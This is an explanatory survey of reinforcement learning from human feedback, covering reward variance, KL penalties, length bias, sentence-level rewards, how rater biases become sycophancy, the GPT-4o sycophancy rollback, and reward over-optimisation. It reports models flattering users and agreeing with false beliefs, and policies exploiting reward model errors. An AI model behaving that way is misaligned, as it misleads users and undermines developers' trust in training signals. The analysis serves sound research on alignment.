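Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 publicly released models of up to 32 billion parameters, all of which started from models that already reasoned at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing before the token limit or from being right more reliably. Solving problems that the original model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model newly solved 29 school problems after training, but the original could already solve each of them within 64 attempts. The paper also found that much longer training modestly improved reasoning, so results from short runs may understate what rewards can do.

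Other experiments did find new abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models only on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew what the models had already read. Reward training never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. But reward training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. They conclude that rewards add abilities when problems are at the edge of what a model can do, and otherwise only sharpen the abilities it already has.

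Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report that training expanded the set of questions a model could solve when each question required two searches and the first result determined the second query. Out of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost the ability to solve one. This is suggestive at best, since a split of five to one could easily arise by chance.

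Researchers also disagree about whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of chained problems and tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way got 69% right, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, rewards extended a model's ability to solve chained problems only if it had first seen worked examples of short chains, even though it could solve each part separately without them.

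Most of this evidence fits the view that rewards mainly make a model's occasional successes more frequent, and can extend its abilities somewhat when those successes are useful steps towards harder tasks. The studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect of longer training on the largest models remains uncertain. Creative and persuasive prose has no solved problems to count, but sampling works the same way there. If the policy writes a paragraph that is both lively and accurate one time in twenty, rewards can make such paragraphs common. The developer needs another source, such as human demonstrations or a stronger model's output, if the policy never writes one. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers widened the range of problems a model could solve. Making high-scoring passages more frequent can also reduce the variety of a policy's writing.

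### Scores that are too close together

A policy may produce both good and bad responses and still learn slowly, because the reward model gives them nearly the same score. The Schrödinger's cat answer in RM-Bench, where one wrong word barely changed the score, is an extreme case. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the policy's average reward for that prompt. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, doubling when the variance falls to an eighth.

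Accuracy does not prevent this, because it depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distance between them. To separate the two, the researchers used one high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained five others to imitate it. On pairs of the policy's responses, the imitations agreed with the stand-in 59% to 66% of the time, and their variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers also made a version of the stand-in that ranked every pair correctly but put the scores closer together, with a variance of 0.11. As scored by the stand-in, the policy trained on this perfectly accurate version improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models.

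After one pass through the training prompts, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule, because only six reward models were tested and one was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. With longer training, improvement under the inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Reward variance does not affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking of responses.

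Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one policy to the next. A developer who picks a reward model from a public ranking should therefore first check how much its scores vary across the policy's own drafts.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens the gaps between close scores, but it doesn't restore the lost information. If the four newsletter paragraphs had scored 0.609, 0.607, 0.606 and 0.602, their advantages would be the same as in the table above. Tiny random errors in the scores would then move the policy as strongly as real differences in quality.

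### What the KL penalty protects

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it negotiate with another copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it won. When they updated both copies, the bots drifted away from human language. One wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that nothing in the reward favoured sticking to English, though newspapers reported that the bots had invented a secret language.

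To solve the problem, the team updated only one bot, kept its partner fixed, and followed every four reward updates with one that trained the bot to imitate human negotiations again. They did not use a KL penalty. The resulting bot beat the imitation model by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3 points, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7, partly because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. Some of what it learned evidently worked only on its training partner.

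A KL penalty would also have discouraged the repetition, and unlike the reward, it can be applied to each token separately. This is possible because the logarithm of π(y|x) / πref(y|x) for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Suppose the reference model would continue with another "to me" once in 10,000 times, and the policy now does so half the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 8.5, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that choice is 0.85 points of reward, while the penalty for ordinary words nearby is almost zero.

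The KL penalty preserves grammar and normal phrasing much better than it preserves meaning. "Can" and "cannot" are both common words, and a reference model may assign a substantial probability to either before "be seen from the Moon". If the policy doubles the probability of "can" from 40% to 80%, the same calculation gives a penalty of only 0.07.

### Longer responses caused by the loss

A policy's responses can grow longer because raters prefer long answers, but also because of the loss, the formula that converts advantages into updates. GRPO divides the credit for each response by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats good and bad responses differently.

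Dividing an advantage of −1.57 equally among a response's tokens gives each token −0.0157 if there are 100 tokens and −0.0039 if there are 400. A long bad response therefore loses less probability than a short one, and the policy drifts towards longer responses when it is wrong. Among good responses, the division favours short ones. Without the division, every token would receive −1.57 regardless of length.

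To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either GRPO or a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. The corrected version divides by a constant instead of each response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. The correction prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias and traced much of it to training on incorrect responses.

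Many developers had read the growth in length as a sign that the models were learning to reason more deeply. That may have been partly true, since responses also lengthened somewhat under the corrected version. But Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation they checked, although the algorithm's published formula does not include it.

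They tested only mathematics, but the division works the same way on a reward model's scores. A below-average newsletter paragraph would lose less probability if the policy padded it. So when a policy's responses grow longer, a developer should check the loss as well as the ratings.

### Scoring smaller pieces

The obvious remedy for equal credit is to reward parts of a response separately. Single tokens are usually too small for this. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that vocabularies contain fragments such as "cod" and "neo", whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. Even a whole word like "not" has no fixed value, since in a description of a false claim it is right before "true" but wrong before "a myth".

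Sentences are easier to judge. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the text up to the end of each sentence, then subtracts the score of the text before that sentence to get the sentence's reward. During policy training, each token receives the rewards of its own sentence and all later ones, because an early choice can influence what comes after. Suppose the three sentences of the paragraph with the stray "not" earn 0.4, 0.4 and −0.7. Ignoring the KL penalty and the method's sentence weights, each token in the first sentence receives 0.1, each token in the second receives −0.3, and each token in the third receives −0.7.

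| Sentence | Its own reward | Credit with sentence rewards | Credit with one reward for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long but only a few metres wide | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nobody could pick it out | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| The story is not a myth | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The faulty sentence now gets most of the blame, but the sentence before it still gets some. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the test described above, this reward model was 2.7% more accurate than one that scores whole responses. Policies trained with this reward model also beat the alternatives on a standard set of chatbot prompts, as judged by a language model.

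Yin and colleagues use even shorter segments, usually a few words long, and start a new one wherever the language model's next-token prediction was uncertain. They report competitive results on three chatbot benchmarks against both whole-response and token-level rewards. Some of the extra work in their method is a rule for dividing the text, another for combining the segment rewards into an overall score, and a separate adjustment for segments at different positions. They fit the reward model to the average segment reward, but policy training maximises the sum, so without a suitable adjustment a policy could increase its total reward just by adding segments with positive rewards.

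Both methods learn from ordinary preference pairs, not from human judgements of individual sentences or segments, so the reward model has to infer which part made the raters choose one response over another. If raters preferred a response for its length or confidence, the rewards for individual parts will reflect that too. Parts are easier to score in artificial arithmetic problems, because a program can check each step. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct steps made models less likely to reach right answers by invalid reasoning.

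A developer can instead keep the single reward and estimate how each token changed the expected reward. One method, VinePPO, stops at a point in the response, has the policy finish the text several times, and averages the rewards. If the average is 0.7 just before the stray "not" and 0.2 just after it, that token lowered the expected reward by about 0.5. This method takes a lot of computation. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, the number of extra continuations grows with the length of the response times the number of continuations per position. Nine continuations at each of 200 tokens would mean generating and scoring 1,800 extra texts for one response.

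Proximal policy optimisation normally avoids this extra computation by training a second network, called a value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. The value model itself takes memory and computation, which is why GRPO leaves it out, and its predictions must be accurate enough to distinguish one token from another. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) improves these predictions by giving the value model information that the policy does not have. Policies trained this way improved faster than those trained with the final reward alone. For the newsletter request, the information might include a note that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. It is harder to say what information would help a value model recognise the token at which a paragraph became dull.

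## Tracing a bias from the ratings to the model's output

A preference among raters reaches a chatbot's users in two steps, first through the reward model and then through policy training. A bias can grow, shrink or change direction at either step, so its size in the ratings does not show how large it will be in the output.

### From the ratings to the reward model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features a reward model responds to by constructing pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (lists and similar formatting), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

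For each feature they took 100 questions. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and set the original answer aside. Any rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother phrasing, and this way both texts have them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. (For vagueness, the questions were about research on language processing, so the paper's authors did the judging.)

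The results use two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

An ideal reward model has a miscalibration of zero. Its skew should match people's, which need not be 50%, since people can have good reasons to prefer an answer with a list. But a reward model can match people's skew and still be miscalibrated. If people prefer the longer answer in half of the pairs and the reward model scores it higher only in the other half, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

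Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same dataset, and examined 2,500 pairs from it to see which responses the raters had chosen. The first column of figures below covers only pairs in which just one response had the feature.

| Feature | Chosen by raters in the training sample | Preferred by reward models in rewritten pairs | Preferred by people in rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
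| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the reward models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | – | 60.1% | 33.7% |

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% for structure may not show amplification, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. In the training sample, the answers also differed in accuracy, tone and much else that could outweigh structure. The figures also count different things. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% perfectly would add 0.64 to the score of a structured answer, so if nothing else differed, it would score the structured version higher every time. People liked the structured rewrites too, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at about 15%. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the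 pairs differed in tone as well as layout.

Jargon is better evidence that reward models learn to reward the wrong feature. Raters chose the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time in the training sample, but people chose it in only a fifth of the rewritten pairs, where it added no substance. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, which raters value. The training pairs did little to help the reward models separate jargon from expertise, and the models preferred jargon more than twice as often as people did. Their miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

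Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that all three judges chose the same answer in only about 16% of the pairs with a clear winner, whereas three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. The judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with such verdicts.

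The reward models preferred the more sycophantic version about as often as people did (about 50% of pairs). Three chatbots used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaces a reward model with a chatbot judge may therefore introduce more sycophancy than the human raters would have.

### Biases from the underlying language model

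Some biases in a reward model come from the pretraining of its underlying language model rather than from its raters, and they remain after the model is trained on preference pairs.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies (up to 256,000) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The reward models also overvalued frequent tokens, which could push a policy towards familiar wording. They gave low scores to the names of some social groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews", possibly as a side effect of training against harmful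 output.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference using psychologists' word lists. One list covers agency (individual achievement and freedom), and the other covers communion (love, family and friendship). Over 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect the meaning of the words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43.

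The language models themselves show the same difference in the probabilities they give these words, even before any training as chatbots. Christian and colleagues also compared them using the exact solution for the best policy. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)) + a constant

This let the researchers treat any two language models as the "before" and "after" of some reward training and calculate what the reward would have been. They gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to write, because the ratio is erratic for rare words. The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, with models of one to 70 billion parameters.

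To find out whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In other runs, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and Gemma and Llama came close together only at roughly 100,000. Even that may not be enough in general, since a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers used a method that deliberately preserves the language model's original abilities and may also preserve its biases.

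The experiments tested only one-word answers, so they don't show how much the effect matters for a whole paragraph. They also had no neutral baseline, so they cannot show whether Gemma or Llama is further from the raters' own values. But both reward models learned from the same ratings, so the ratings cannot explain the difference between them. Inherited bias might also help explain the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained without political content.

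The KL penalty does not protect against this bias if a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same language model. The reference model then shares the reward model's bias, so the penalty keeps the policy close to a biased model while the reward strengthens the bias.

### From the reward model to the policy

The effect of a reward on a policy's behavior can be calculated exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives it for the case where a user states a false belief. The paper's β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, but in the formulas below, β is the KL coefficient itself.

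Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g is then the share of responses that agree. Let w(y) stand for exp(r(x, y) / β), the factor by which the exact solution multiplies the reference probability of y before dividing by Z(x). Since Z(x) is the average of w over the reference model's responses,

agreement after training = average of (g × w) / average of w

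with both averages taken over the reference model's responses. Subtracting the agreement before training, which is the average of g, gives

change in agreement = [average of (g × w) − average of g × average of w] / average of w

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the reference model's agreeing responses have larger weights, on average, than its correcting ones. The same derivation applies to features other than sycophancy. If g marked responses containing a list, or the word "delve", the formula would give the change in their share.

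Because g is only ever 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If p is the share of agreeing responses before training, m₁ their average weight and m₀ the average weight of the correcting responses, then

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Suppose that raters comparing answers to the user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Suppose also that the reference model agrees with such users 30% of the time, and that the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with or corrects the user. With β at 0.1, the weight of an agreeing answer is exp(0.20 / 0.1), or 7.4 times that of a correcting one. By the formula, the rate of agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.4 / 2.9, or 46 percentage points.

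| β | Factor on the odds of agreeing | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

The raters in this example are nearly evenly split, and the reward model reproduces their split without error. Policy training then amplifies their slight preference for agreeing answers. Best-of-N sampling can amplify it even more, because it selects an agreeing answer whenever the drafts include one, however small the gap in reward. That happens 76% of the time with four drafts and over 99% with 16.

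The increase also depends on the factor p × (1 − p). If the reference model agreed with the myth only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model answers confidently regardless of what the user believes. Training the model on accurate demonstrations before reward training can therefore limit a bias even if the developer has not found it in the ratings.

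### When the same pressure reduces agreement

This example relies heavily on the assumption that responses within each group receive equal rewards. In practice, some corrections are clumsy and others tactful, so their rewards can differ, and the exponential in the weights gives the highest-scoring responses far more influence as β falls.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.20, while 95% of the correcting answers score −0.05 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally tactful, score 0.95. The correcting answers average zero, so the average gap is still 0.20 in favour of agreement. With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 34%, as before. With β at 0.1, it falls below 1%, because the tactful corrections take nearly all the probability. A few extremely flattering answers with very high scores would have the opposite effect. The average gap reliably predicts the direction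 of change only when optimisation is weak. The change is then roughly p × (1 − p) × gap / β, which gives 4.2 percentage points for the example at β = 1, close to the exact 4.4.

Counting wins in the ratings can mislead too. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, and lopsided losses weigh heavily in that average. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of the corrections. A developer who checks the ratings for sycophancy should therefore look at how lopsided the choices are as well as which answers win.

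Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions in one of two ways. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer with a remark such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

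On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The researchers then split the prompts by whether the agreeing responses scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling with a different language model. Choosing from more drafts made sycophantic answers more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. This fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported for Claude 2. Across all the prompts, a model trained with proximal policy optimisation was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

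The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, because the researchers measured the gap on one model's responses and it predicted the behaviour of another. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The instruction to support the user also produces a warmer, more encouraging style. Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length, and they acknowledge that the reward models may therefore have responded to the style. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. Companies often use much larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

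Raters could favour agreement out of politeness to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. The conjecture would apply to ratings that chatbot users give during ordinary conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

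OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the users' ratings probably made the shift larger, because users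 sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose agreeing with a false belief scores 0.2 lower than correcting it on the main reward, but 0.5 higher on the users' ratings. If the main reward gets 80% of the weight and the ratings get 20%, agreeing scores 0.06 lower overall. With β at 0.1, training nearly halves the odds of agreeing. If the split is 60% to 40%, agreeing scores 0.08 higher, and training more than doubles the odds. The two rewards are the same in both cases, and each may look reasonable to a developer who inspects them separately.

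OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations had good results, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model. That was weak evidence of quality, since the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to earn.

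The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

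The case fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe but does not prove that the mechanism was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the rewards, their weights or the rate of sycophantic answers. To isolate the cause, the company would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward, and it has not reported such a comparison. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it offers no evidence that memory does so generally.

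### Over-optimisation

So far the reward model has represented its raters' preferences correctly, but reward models also make mistakes, and a policy trained hard enough will exploit them. Over-optimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to measure falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until the training run collapsed.

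Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these to train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score first rose and then fell, following one of two formulas:

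best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at d = a / b. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1) / N, or 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

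Larger reward models and more preference pairs led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance of the policy from its starting point, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

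Later studies found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that removing the separate reward model does not help. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem either, and may have made it worse. *APLOT* (2025) tested several reward models by best-of-N on unfamiliar prompts. With one seven-billion-parameter policy, the true score of the drafts chosen by several of these models levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 2, which corresponds to only about 19 drafts. With the paper's own reward model, the true score kept rising over the whole range.

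How far a policy can usefully move depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all responses that would suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The policy has room to improve when K is the smaller term, but when K is the larger, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit, and the policy may start to exploit errors instead.

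With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the second term is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise the term to 9.9 and the limit to 4.5σ, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about 14%. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion parameters that labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

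These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from whoever labelled its data. They cannot detect a bias in the labels, because the gold model both labels the pairs and scores the outcome. In the Great Wall example, a gold model with the raters' 55 to 45 leaning would give the policy steadily higher scores as its rate of agreeing with the myth rose from 30% to 96%. A developer would notice the change only by counting how often the policy agrees with claims known to be false.

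## Judging relevance and coherence

A developer can count how often a policy agrees with false claims because the right answers are known. Readers also want a response to address the question and its sentences to fit together, but there is no list of right answers for checking either.

### Five qualities that come apart

Relevance is how well a response addresses the request. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together. Local coherence is how well neighbouring sentences connect, including whether words such as "it" and "therefore" have something to refer back to. Global coherence is how well the whole text keeps to its purpose without contradicting itself. Fluency is the quality of the grammar, spelling and phrasing. Correctness is whether the statements are true.

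Suppose a pupil asks, "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" Each of these answers has one of the qualities and lacks another.

| Answer | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long. Its builders used brick, stone and packed earth. | Correctness | Relevance |
| Therefore it is too narrow to see from there. The Great Wall is only a few metres wide. The Moon is very far away. | Global coherence | Local coherence |
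| No, the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon. The Moon's orbit is an ellipse. An ellipse has two foci. | Local coherence | Global coherence |
| No. Wall too thin, Moon too far, nobody see it. | Relevance | Fluency |
| Yes. The Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long, which makes it large enough to see from the Moon. | Fluency | Correctness |

A reader can spot the first four faults without knowing anything about the wall. The last answer gives no sign that anything is wrong.

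### How people and programs measure them

Raters usually score these qualities on a scale, following written definitions that vary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Coverage, the share of the source's important information that the summary includes, is one form of relevance. A summary was coherent if it was easy to understand on its own and free of English errors. This definition mixes coherence with fluency and doesn't require the summary to keep to a subject. The answer that changes subject to ellipses could earn a 7 for coherence because every sentence is clear.

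*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives GPT-4 a stricter definition of coherence for judging summaries. A coherent summary must build, sentence by sentence, into an organised account of a topic, and fluency is a separate criterion. A wandering answer would lose marks under this definition. The prompt also treats relevance differently, by penalising redundant or unimportant content, so a summary that copied out the whole article would score poorly on relevance even though it covered everything.

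A coherence score is therefore hard to interpret without the definition the judge was given. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still gives an AI judge almost exactly the 2020 definition. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which used AI judgements in place of human ones, has the same four headings and includes a worked example for the judge. In the example, one summary of a Reddit post gets 7 for coherence, 9 for accuracy and 6 for coverage, and the other gets 3, 4 and 8. Recording only a preference for the first summary would not show that the second covered more of the post.

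Another test is to damage a text on purpose and check whether its score drops. Stiennon and colleagues did this with two reward models they had trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The figures show how often each model scored the better version higher.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's title | The title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
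| A summary | The same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's first three sentences | The same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| The post's title | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| A summary | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The reward models almost always detected a title from the wrong post, which is a failure of relevance, but detected shuffled sentences much less often. Some shuffled versions probably read about as well as the original, so 100% detection is unrealistic, but the gap is large. Scores from ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, hardly change when sentences are shuffled.

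The last row uses posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the summary with the irrelevant question higher about two times in three, probably because over half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where many posters do want advice. If so, this data bias damages relevance, and a policy trained on that reward model could learn to end its summaries with an irrelevant question.

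### Why human judgements should help

One reason to expect RLHF to improve both relevance and coherence is that it trains a model on readers' judgements of whole responses, whereas next-token training rewards likely words.

The first premise is only partly right. Next-token training does ignore how much an error matters. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between "can" and "cannot" at one point in a text, and between "large" and "big" at another. Each split adds 0.69 to the loss, though only the choice between "can" and "cannot" affects whether the text is true. Stiennon and colleagues make the same point by contrasting invented facts with choices between synonyms. They add that this training teaches a model to imitate bad human writing as well as good, and that a model writing its own text can encounter situations its training never covered.

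The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so a model that loses track of the subject will predict later words badly. Next-token training therefore also teaches coherence, and a perfect predictor of human text would write as coherently as people do.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the length of the text and the care of the reader. Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care by having raters read each summary without the original post and write down what they took it to mean before comparing it with another. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. The summaries were also under 48 tokens long, so raters could easily judge each one in full. Raters who skim a long report may judge little more than its opening and layout.

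Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the drafts differ in the quality concerned. If every draft is coherent, raters will choose between them on some other basis, and the reward model will learn that instead. Human feedback should therefore most improve whichever quality the starting model handles least reliably.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of the argument. People on Reddit often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The team fine-tuned language models on about 123,000 of these posts and then collected some 65,000 human comparisons. They trained reward models on the comparisons, and trained policies against the reward models with β set to 0.05.

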